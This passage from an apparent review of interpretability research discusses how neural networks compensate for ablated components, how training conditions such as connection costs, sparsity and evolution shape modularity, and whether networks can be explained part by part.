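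Rushing and Nanda estimate normalisation's contribution at about 30%, but describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the repair. The two shares can be very different. If a head's direct effect is 1 and later changes restore 0.5, then 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair. Rushing and Nanda also had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get the average, and they call the result a rough indication rather than a precise measurement.

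A second source of repair is a small number of neurons in the last MLP layer. Rushing and Nanda call them erasure neurons because they lower the score of the token that an earlier head raised. When that head is removed, they lower the score less. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined.

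The neurons that contribute most to the repair vary from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in a final layer change slightly after an ablation and that most of these changes cancel out. Picking the largest positive changes after the fact therefore makes the repair seem to involve fewer neurons than it does, and the sum of those changes can exceed the whole repair.

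Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain compensation by suggesting that the residual stream holds a provisional answer, which each layer corrects. A later head can therefore do a job that an earlier one failed to do. In support, they found that one head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less when they added three times its own output to its input, as if the job were already done. But later layers did not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that continue repeated text or heads that attend to the previous token. Some jobs may be too basic or too complicated for later layers to repeat.

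### An opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a model can appear to compensate for an ablation without any new mechanism switching on. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the score of the right answer, and a later unit always subtracts 0.4 times the head's contribution. In the intact model, the unit subtracts 1.2, so together they add 1.8. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 1.8. A researcher who expected a loss of 3.0 would conclude that the model had compensated for 1.2 of it, even though the later unit followed the same rule throughout.

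A single ablation can't distinguish this from a real substitute. The table compares how much three kinds of later unit would add to the score as the head's signal weakens.

| Head's contribution | Unit that subtracts a fixed proportion | Backup that steps in gradually | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (intact) | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

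All three units change by 1.2 when the head is removed, so an experimenter has to weaken the signal gradually to identify the switch, and examine the intact model to tell the other two apart.

Ahmad and colleagues did this with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). The models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, the verdict depended largely on one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core. Replacing these neurons' values with their values on the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53% to 57%.

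The experimenters then set the core to a range of values. If its activation is *a* on the statement and *a*′ on the partner, they used

(*a* + *a*′)/2 + λ(*a* − *a*′)/2,

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the core as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. At each dose, they measured a later unit's contribution E as the amount of the preference that disappeared when they gave that unit its value from the partner statement too, with the core at the matching dose. According to their law,

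E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the unit contributes independently of the core's signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution follows that signal. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay. For a late neuron in Gemma, own averages about −0.22 and γ is −0.73. By the law, this neuron lowers the preference for the right verdict by about 0.94 in the intact model and by 0.22 when the core is neutral, but raises it by about 0.51 when the core has the partner's value.

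Conventional ablations also correspond to doses, but experimenters don't choose their size. If a core neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on its partner, the halfway point is 3, and setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −1.5, which more than completely reverses the signal. If the activations are 3.2 and 2.8, the same ablation is a dose of −15. Setting the neuron to its average usually gives a dose nearer 0, but the dose can still be large when the neuron's activations on the two statements are close. This could explain some of the variation between prompts that Rushing and Nanda found.

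### How well the law fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on 81 later units, selected for weights that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "wrong". The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That count shows how many units respond to the core, but doesn't measure how closely each one follows a straight line. The proportion of counterweights also depends partly on how the units were chosen.

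The researchers tested the straight line by fitting it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and using it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range, and the line explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The fit required separate values of "own" for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using each unit's average.

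A slightly curved line fits the measurements better than a straight one, with about a sixth of the squared error. Joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error. The curvature is small but real, so the linear law is an approximation. Each measurement is also an average over hundreds of statement pairs, and units that switch on at a different dose for each prompt could produce a similarly smooth average.

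The intact models provide better evidence against a dormant reserve, since many of the units were already opposing the right verdict there. But other units contributed nothing in the intact models, and they also count as "counterweights" if their slope is negative. For example, a unit with an own value of 1.2 and a γ of −1.2 adds nothing in the intact model and 1.2 when the core is neutral, like the gradual backup in the table. Most people would still call that unit a backup. For such units, the disagreement is partly about whether a steady response counts as backup.

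The law also breaks down beyond a dose of −1, where the units' responses level off and the line overestimates them. Setting a neuron to zero can easily produce such a dose, so the law doesn't predict the results of many of the ablations it is meant to explain.

Ahmad and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the names task in GPT-2 small, with two of the regular name mover heads as the core. Ten other heads in the circuit come late enough to respond, and seven of them fit the law, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had the strongest slope, with a γ of −0.89, and the next strongest was −0.13. Callum McDougall and colleagues had already shown that this head lowers the score of whatever token the model is currently predicting, so it suppresses the answer less when the mover heads stop contributing. Five of the other six were backup name movers. The last was a regular name mover,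 which, unlike the negative mover, presumably supports the answer in the intact model.

Two of the other three heads, both backups, barely responded to the core. The third had a curved response because it depended on the core mainly through the strong negative mover. When the researchers controlled the negative mover together with the core, the third head's response became nearly straight. The division into seven heads that passed and three that failed is not very firm, because a different choice of reference values made all ten pass, and leaving out the intact model's measurements made two of the seven fail.

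The weights partly predict the slopes. Units whose input weights align more closely with the direction in which the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four larger models. This alignment doesn't show whether a unit supports or opposes the signal, and it predicts the unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

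Rushing and Nanda thought compensation was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues claim to have found one. Their evidence covers true-or-false verdicts in four models and one task in a fifth model, always at a single token. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. However, they replaced a signal with its opposite, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing a head does, so the normalisation effect that Rushing and Nanda described can still occur in ordinary ablations.

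### Consequences for finding modules

Compensation affects how ablation ranks a model's parts. Suppose one head adds 3.0 to the model's score, but a later unit offsets 40% of the loss when the head is removed. Ablating the head then lowers the score by 1.8, so it ranks below a head that adds 2.0 and has no compensation. This ranking is right if the later unit is a fixed counterweight, which cancels part of the head's effect even in the intact model, because the head's net contribution is then 1.8. If the later unit is a backup that acts only when the head is missing, the head contributes the full 3.0 to the intact model, and ablation understates its contribution.

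Compensation can bias double dissociations in either direction. The removed module looks less important than it is if later components make up for its loss on its own task, and the two tasks look more independent than they are if those components make up for it on the other task. Studies that disable the neurons for one cognitive domain are open to both errors. A researcher can estimate the size of these errors by measuring the damage twice, once with the later components held at their original values and once with them free to respond. Removing suspected substitutes together also helps, because each can look useless when removed alone.

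Rushing and Nanda think that the conclusions of most circuit studies still hold, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and remain important even if repair hides much of their effect. Conclusions about borderline components are less reliable, especially when some components are repaired much more than others.

Compensation also shows that parts are coupled, and any coupling violates causal modularity on its strictest reading. Woodward's condition is milder because it concerns the rule a component follows, not the value it produces. A unit that subtracts 0.4 times a head's contribution still follows that rule after the head is removed, so a researcher can use the rule to predict what an intervention on the head will do.

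A network with such couplings can still be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense if they are few and each can be described with one or two numbers. The Chinchilla results suggest that strong couplings may be few, because removing an attention layer strongly affected few later attention layers. The Pythia-160M results are less encouraging, because different neurons compensated for a removed head on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues measured each slope on only one task, so it is unknown whether two units keep the same coupling on another. If they do, the coupling can be part of an explanation of the network, but if it has to be measured again for every kind of prompt, the two units can hardly be understood separately.

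## How training conditions change modularity

Most of the experiments described so far examined networks trained in the ordinary way. Other experiments vary the training to find out which conditions produce separate parts and which produce shared parts.

### Changing goals and costly connections

Kashtan and Alon (2005) ran the oldest of these experiments to study why biological networks are modular. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, they simulated evolution by letting the best-performing networks in each generation leave more copies of themselves, with random changes. Such simulations had typically produced highly non-modular networks, but Kashtan and Alon obtained modular ones by repeatedly switching between goals that shared subproblems.

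One of Kashtan and Alon's tasks used an artificial retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on either side count as objects. One goal is to report whether both sides contain an object, and the other is to report whether at least one does. A network could first compute *l* and *r*, which are 1 if the left or right side contains an object and 0 otherwise, and then answer yes if *l* + *r* exceeds a threshold. This network can switch goals by moving the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5. A network that mixes all eight pixels from the start may have to change many weights. Kashtan and Alon suggest that changing the goal during evolution favours networks that are close to good solutions for each goal, and that these networks are modular.

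Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. But in the gene-network simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the target changed. Modularity also depends on how the weights change. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that adding random numbers to the weights, the usual way to simulate mutation, led to modularity only in special situations. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, also adds to the weights, but not randomly.

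Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modular networks without changing the goal. They evolved networks on the retina task for 25,000 generations, selecting either for performance alone or for both performance and low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The table gives medians for structural modularity (Q), accuracy and adaptation time.

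| Result | Performance alone | Performance and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right pixels fall into different groups | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Some neurons solve each half perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The adaptation times come from networks that had already mastered the first goal, so the higher accuracy of the low-cost networks doesn't explain the difference between them. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, as did shuffling pixel positions, so geometry doesn't explain the result either.

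Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect performance at every level of modularity, so selection for performance alone would not favor modular ones. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, lower cost correlated with higher modularity.

Connection costs also raised Q, though by less, on a task that requires information from all eight pixels and has no natural division. Sparse wiring can therefore look modular even when the task has no separate parts, which is another reason not to infer function from a high Q.

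### When separate neurons are the cheapest code

Penalising a network's total activity can also favour separate neurons for separate variables. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell et al., 2024) works out when the code with the lowest penalty gives each variable its own neurons, in networks whose activations can't be negative.

The main idea needs only two variables, *a* and *b*, and two neurons. A separate code uses *a* + 1 and *b* + 1. A mixed code uses (*a* + *b*)/√2 + *c* and (*a* − *b*)/√2 + *c*, where *c* is the smallest constant that keeps both neurons from going negative. The next layer can recover *a* and *b* equally easily from either code. If the cost is the average sum of the squared activations, it depends on which pairs of values occur:

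| Equally likely values of (*a*, *b*) | Cost of separate code | Cost of mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

The two variables are uncorrelated in both rows, but only in one row can *a* and *b* be extreme at the same time. When they can, a mixed neuron needs a large constant to stay above zero, and that constant raises its activity on every input. Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition for modularity in linear networks that reproduce their inputs, and tested its predictions in nonlinear and recurrent networks.

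This agrees with results from the multitask recurrent networks described earlier, which formed clusters of neurons when activations had to be positive but spread the same computations over many neurons when activations could be negative. The values in a transformer's residual stream can be negative, so the theory gives no reason to expect separate variables to occupy separate positions there.

Segregation can also arise without a special penalty during training. Dobs and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained one image classifier to recognise both faces and objects. Disabling the filters that mattered most for one task harmed mainly that task. The two tasks shared early layers and separated more in later ones. Other categories separated to varying degrees. Classifiers trained on only faces or only objects did poorly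 on the other task, which suggests that the two need different features. The result fits Armstrong and colleagues' untested proposal that separate neurons develop for data with little in common.

### One picture, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that had almost identical outputs but were developed in very different ways. Each network draws a single picture. It receives a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The finished picture shows everything the network can do, and each hidden neuron's activations over all the pixels can also be viewed as a picture.

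The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced the next generation by randomly changing the parents' networks. These changes could alter weights and add neurons and connections. Users had no fixed target and often continued from one another's results. One line of descent led to a skull, and others to a butterfly and an apple.

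To make the second set, Kumar and colleagues rearranged each evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the evolved network's picture. The trained network's skull looks the same as the evolved one's.

The networks are very different internally. The evolved skull network has only 24 distinct activation patterns. Left–right symmetry appears in its early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons show irregular, patchy patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues found similar disorder in the trained butterfly and apple networks, and in networks that used only ReLU neurons.

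They describe the trained networks as having a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each used in a different context. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. In their example, an image generator can't change a person's hair colour without also changing the foliage behind them. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", in which each regularity has one mechanism and independent features have separate ones.

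Fracture, unlike entanglement, is compatible with causal modularity. A network with two separate adders, one for apples and one for bricks, is fractured, but a researcher could study or disable either adder without affecting the other. Csordás and colleagues found something close to this in networks trained on two additions. Such a network is inefficient to explain because the researcher has to explain addition twice.

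### The weight-sweep test

Kumar and colleagues tested this difference by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swings the stem without changing the fruit. Varying a weight in the trained networks usually distorts the whole picture and breaks its symmetry. Even a weight that changes the trained apple's size also changes its stem.

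Kumar and colleagues illustrated their paper with sweeps chosen to show both kinds of network at their best, and published all the others. But they judged by eye whether a change was meaningful, without a numerical score.

Kumar and colleagues tested in two ways whether the trained network was well organised along directions other than its neurons, as Saha and colleagues found in recurrent networks. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, made the trained skull's hidden patterns only slightly more orderly. They also changed a column of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still changed coherently, but the trained one still did not.

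These checks make a hidden organisation less likely but don't rule it out, because a random direction will usually cut across any special directions that exist. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, learned maps clearly separated two decisions, while random maps with the same amount of stretching barely separated them. A stronger test would train a map to separate, say, the trained apple's stem from its fruit, and then try to change each alone.

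### Where the difference comes from

The comparison does not isolate gradient descent as the cause, because the evolved networks have few connections while the trained ones could use every connection between neighbouring layers. Clune and colleagues had already shown that sparse connections favour modularity. When Kumar and colleagues tried to train the evolved skull's original sparse architecture by gradient descent, all three attempts failed to reproduce the picture.

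The fixed goal may matter more than the training algorithm. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce specific Picbreeder images without human selection. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore blame pursuing a single fixed objective, and argue that the order of discoveries matters. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry.

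Human selection also gives the evolved networks an advantage on the weight-sweep test. Picbreeder repeatedly made random changes to networks and kept those whose pictures people liked. A network that still produced coherent pictures after small changes was more likely to leave descendants, so the sweeps measure something close to what the process selected for. The other networks' training did not reward coherent pictures after a weight changed, and the single picture they were trained on contains no information about which features of a skull should vary separately.

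The networks are also tiny, and each learns only one picture. A network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues consider this an open question and say more examples might instead improve scores while increasing fracture.

### The conjecture about large models

Kumar and colleagues propose that large models may be fractured and entangled too. Their evidence is mostly inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but made mistakes when replacing chosen words in a sentence. It could also draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

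These failures don't establish separate mechanisms, because a model with a single adder would also give inconsistent answers if it sometimes passed the adder the wrong numbers. GPT-4 answered the question about animals correctly, which could mean either that the mechanisms had merged or that the model had learned to cover more cases separately. Deciding between these explanations requires intervening inside the model.

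The circuit comparisons described earlier do include interventions, and their results are mixed. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums written in words worked equally well on sums written in digits, so addition was not fractured between the two formats. In GPT-2 Medium, two tasks used the same copying heads. Kumar and colleagues cite other work in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules, and a model trained on the board game Othello updates its representation of the board with rules for particular positions. Large models may well have unified mechanisms for some operations and fractured ones for others.

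### Forgetting and an auxiliary loss

Two follow-ups looked for practical consequences of this difference. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied why networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones. Their simplest example is the function |*x*|, which a network can compute as

*y* = *k*(ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)),

with *k* = 1. The single weight *k* controls both sides. If further training on positive inputs raises *k* to 1.1, the function stays symmetric, and training back to the original slope restores both sides.

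Lehman and Stanley repeated this cycle many times, training on one part of the input range and measuring the error on the other. They compared networks built by hand to share one mechanism with networks trained from scratch. In this experiment and a similar one with Picbreeder images, the unified networks forgot substantially less. Training new networks to copy the unified networks' internal representations also reduced forgetting. The advantage has limits, because a large enough change in slope can break even the hand-built network's symmetry.

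The example also shows that a network can resist forgetting without being unified. Suppose a network instead computes *k*₁ReLU(*x*) + *k*₂ReLU(−*x*), with a separate weight for each side. Training on positive inputs then leaves *k*₂ unchanged, so the network forgets nothing about negative inputs. This network is fractured but not entangled, so low forgetting is evidence against harmful entanglement but doesn't necessarily show that a network has one mechanism for each concept.

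In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to improve representations during ordinary gradient descent. They trained a second network, called a unified factored organiser, to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. An extra loss trained the main network to keep its activations easy to reconstruct while it learned its task. With this loss, a network trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly developed hidden patterns that followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely.

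Sheppard and colleagues also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. In a typical run with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks weights during training, the transformer took about 79,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new examples. In median runs, the fastest version that combined weight decay with the extra loss needed about a twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. When neither version used weight decay, adding the extra loss could reduce the number of steps more than a hundredfold. These figures count only the transformer's own training steps.

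The speed-up suggests that the extra loss helps networks find general rules, at least on this small task. It is only indirect evidence about modularity, because activations can be easy to compress when they follow a regular pattern, even if every neuron takes part in it. Testing whether the method produces separable parts would require changing or disabling one part and checking how the others are affected.

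### Penalising connections between clusters

Training can also target structural modularity directly, as Filan and colleagues did with their eigenvalue penalty. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler score for a weight matrix whose inputs and outputs they had divided into clusters:

C = Σ(same cluster) W²ᵢⱼ / Σ(all) W²ᵢⱼ.

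C is the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters. If four connections have weights of 9, 9, 1 and 1, and only the 9s lie inside clusters, C is 162/164, or about 0.99. The same share calculated from absolute weights is only 0.90, because squaring exaggerates large weights.

Ordinary training left C low. Golechha and colleagues used a spectral method to divide a network trained on CIFAR-10 into two clusters. C was about 0.6, meaning that about 40% of the squared weight crossed between the clusters, while a random division gave a C of 0.5. They therefore call the clusters in pre-trained models highly enmeshed.

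They then rewarded a high C during training, using four equal clusters fixed arbitrarily in advance. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly even with completely separate clusters in every component. In the CIFAR-10 network, some clusters became necessary and nearly sufficient for certain classes, such as trucks, but arbitrary clusters in the same network trained without the reward specialised just as much. When they trained a Gemma model further on chemistry questions, its clusters hardly specialised with or without the reward, and the modular version performed worse.

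This result is less surprising given how little of the network the reward separates. The reward acts on individual weight matrices, so another layer can mix what the clusters have kept apart. In the CIFAR-10 network, it discouraged only 1,024 connections out of about 271,000 parameters. Fixed clusters of equal size also may not match the natural divisions of a task, and Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong scale.

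The clusters did not specialize, but separating them made circuits smaller and therefore easier to study. An automatic procedure that removed unneeded connections kept 61% more parameters per image class in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network than in the clustered one. The connections that training discouraged are too few to account for this difference, so training must have changed the rest of the network as well.

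### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took sparsity much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes it difficult for the model to spread a concept over many channels.

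The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few neurons and other channels as possible and fixed the rest at their average values. The target was an error of 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit's components severely harmed performance on its task.

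The factor of 16 probably exaggerates the difference in complexity. Gao and colleagues removed whole neurons and channels rather than single connections, then counted every nonzero weight between the ones that remained. If 40 neurons in a dense model read from 40 channels, all 1,600 connections are counted, even if few of them matter. A sparse model has already lost most of its unimportant connections during training, so its count is less inflated.

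The circuits are better evidence. The circuit for quotation marks uses only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the circuit should mistake long nested lists for lists that aren't nested. For example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The complete model did make this mistake, as did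 similarly capable dense models.

In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other jobs, though less than in dense models. Interpreting each circuit took Gao and colleagues about a day of manual work, guided by examples of the task. They hope people could understand the quotation-mark circuit without such examples, because its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The main bracket channels have 283, and the researchers expect that circuit to be difficult to trace without examples. To show that two circuits are separate modules, an experimenter would also have to check that deleting one does not impair performance on the other's task.

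These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

### Applying the results to ordinary networks

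These experiments show that a task does not determine how modular a network will be. Networks with the same outputs can have different internal organisations, and which one develops depends on training penalties, data, starting weights and the order of learning. Anyone making a general claim about whether neural networks are modular therefore has to specify which training conditions it covers.

Building a modular network for a task proves that the task doesn't require entanglement, but not that other networks for the same task are modular. For example, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers could each be explained separately, but the same was not true of the dense models used for comparison. Dobs and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence in this section that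 ordinary training can separate functions, because they added no pressure towards modularity.

Sparse models need far more compute partly because many of their neurons stopped working during training and current hardware handles scattered connections inefficiently. Dense networks may also gain a great deal from sharing neurons among mechanisms, as the theory of superposition suggests. But the factor of 100 to 1,000 includes the other causes, so it can't be used to estimate how much ordinary networks depend on shared neurons.

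Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect the two kinds of model. They trained a sparse transformer alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before each attention and MLP layer. Training required predictions to stay accurate when a run switched from one model to the other. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other kind of mark. A similar test on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

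The bridges show that the dense model contains a direction that influences the choice of quotation mark, but not that the dense model computes this signal with the same few connections as the sparse model. Two layers can turn matching inputs into matching outputs by different means, as the evolved and trained skull networks did. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict which of the dense model's weights matter for quotation marks, then change those weights and check whether other abilities survive.

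## Whether explanation part by part survives distributed computation

Most research on the mechanisms inside neural networks assumes that researchers can understand a network by explaining its parts separately and then combining the explanations. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. If computation is distributed, there may be no good way to break the network into parts, or a part's function may depend so much on the other parts that nobody can describe it alone.

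### What weak interactions make possible

The classic argument for this assumption comes from Simon's work on nearly decomposable systems. Simon agreed that the whole of a complex system is more than the sum of its parts, but only in the sense that it is hard in practice to infer the behaviour of the whole from the parts and the laws of their interaction. This is much easier when the interactions are weak. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are so weak that a physicist can treat each molecule as independent. The forces matter more in a denser gas, but Simon pointed out that treating the molecules as independent still works as a first approximation, and the interactions can then be added.

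Among 100 parts, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three might interact. The parts might instead form ten groups of ten, with each group affecting the others only through one overall quantity, as each room in Simon's building affects the others through its average temperature. A researcher would then have 450 pairs of parts to study within the groups and 45 pairs of groups. That makes 495 pairs in total, a tenth of the original 4,950.

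Independence also makes hypotheses easier to test. In an argument about problem-solving, Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, about 500 attempts are enough. Similarly, a researcher with 100 hypotheses about each of ten parts can test them one part at a time only if the result for one part doesn't depend on what the others do.

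Even weak interactions can make a part-by-part explanation inaccurate if there are enough of them. Suppose each of 100 parts adds 1 to an output, and each pair of parts adds another 0.01. The 4,950 interactions add up to 49.5, about half as much as the parts contribute individually. But if each interaction is positive or negative at random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically only about 0.7 in size.

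Simon's building is also convenient because the heat flow between two rooms is proportional to their temperature difference. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that nonlinear causes are a problem for near-decomposability. In a neural network, a weak signal from another part has no effect on a neuron far below its threshold but can activate one just below it. Two parts can therefore be almost independent on most inputs but strongly coupled on a few.

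### Decomposition and localisation

Philosophers of science have studied how biologists explain systems part by part and where this approach breaks down. The standard account is Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993). As Bechtel explains in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, a mechanistic model identifies a system's components and attributes a specific task to each. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook distinguish the strategy of decomposition, which breaks what the system does into sub-functions, from that of localisation, which assigns each one to a part of the system.

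Localisation can fail even when the decomposition is right. In the first four-neuron network described earlier, "report *a*" and "report *b*" are a correct division of the work, but no single neuron performs either.

Part-by-part explanation may fail more seriously in biology. According to the thesis *Decomposing complexity*, one challenge in Bechtel and Richardson's book is that biochemical pathways may lack the modular structure that biochemists assume when they study parts in isolation. *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (Silberstein and Chemero, 2013) argues that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that use neither localization nor decomposition. *The compatibility of complex systems and reduction* (Bechtel, 2001) responds to enthusiasts for whole-system models by arguing that decomposition, though extremely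 challenging, is compatible with complexity and provides the foundation for such models.

### The argument from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that explaining modern AI part by part is the wrong approach. They describe AI models as complex systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections and properties that emerge only at large scale. They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and that few psychologists explain behaviour by measuring what every neuron contributes.

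These examples are better arguments against explaining a system by its very small parts than against explaining it by parts at all. Meteorologists divide the atmosphere into pressure systems and fronts, or into the cells of a computer model, and work out how neighbouring parts affect one another. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge of reductionism for a similar reason. They argue that mechanisms exist at many levels and that looking for them does not require treating the lowest level as the most important.

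Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are too large for a short explanation to capture. Such a model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture the model, a far smaller model would have been enough. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, where dangerous failures often occur.

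The point about unusual cases has some experimental support. When Braun and colleagues reduced a small language model to the parameter components it needed, the model lost the last improvements in its predictions. The size argument is weaker against explanation by parts, because such an explanation can be very long if each piece is short and people can use the pieces separately. For example, an engineer can repair an aircraft's brakes without remembering how its radio works.

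They also argue that components matter less than their organisation, because models often behave much as before when someone removes whole layers. But redundancy and compensation can produce the same result in a network with well-defined parts, so this evidence does not decide the question.

Researchers spent months finding components involved in a single task in a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, but those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset responded to quite different kinds in another. These cases suggest that a part's apparent function can depend on the examples used to identify it.

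Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which they call a top-down approach. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. But this also requires some separability, because changing a pattern for honesty is useful for control only if most of the model's other abilities stay intact.

### Explaining the training instead

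In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) recommend understanding networks through their architecture, objective and learning rule rather than through their trained weights. Their reason is that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights that nobody can interpret the way they can interpret the code.

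Lillicrap and Kording argue that some knowledge cannot be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has no such short list, because the rules left out would still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Recognising objects requires many facts that do not follow from a general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters.

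They also question the comparison with gases. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth.

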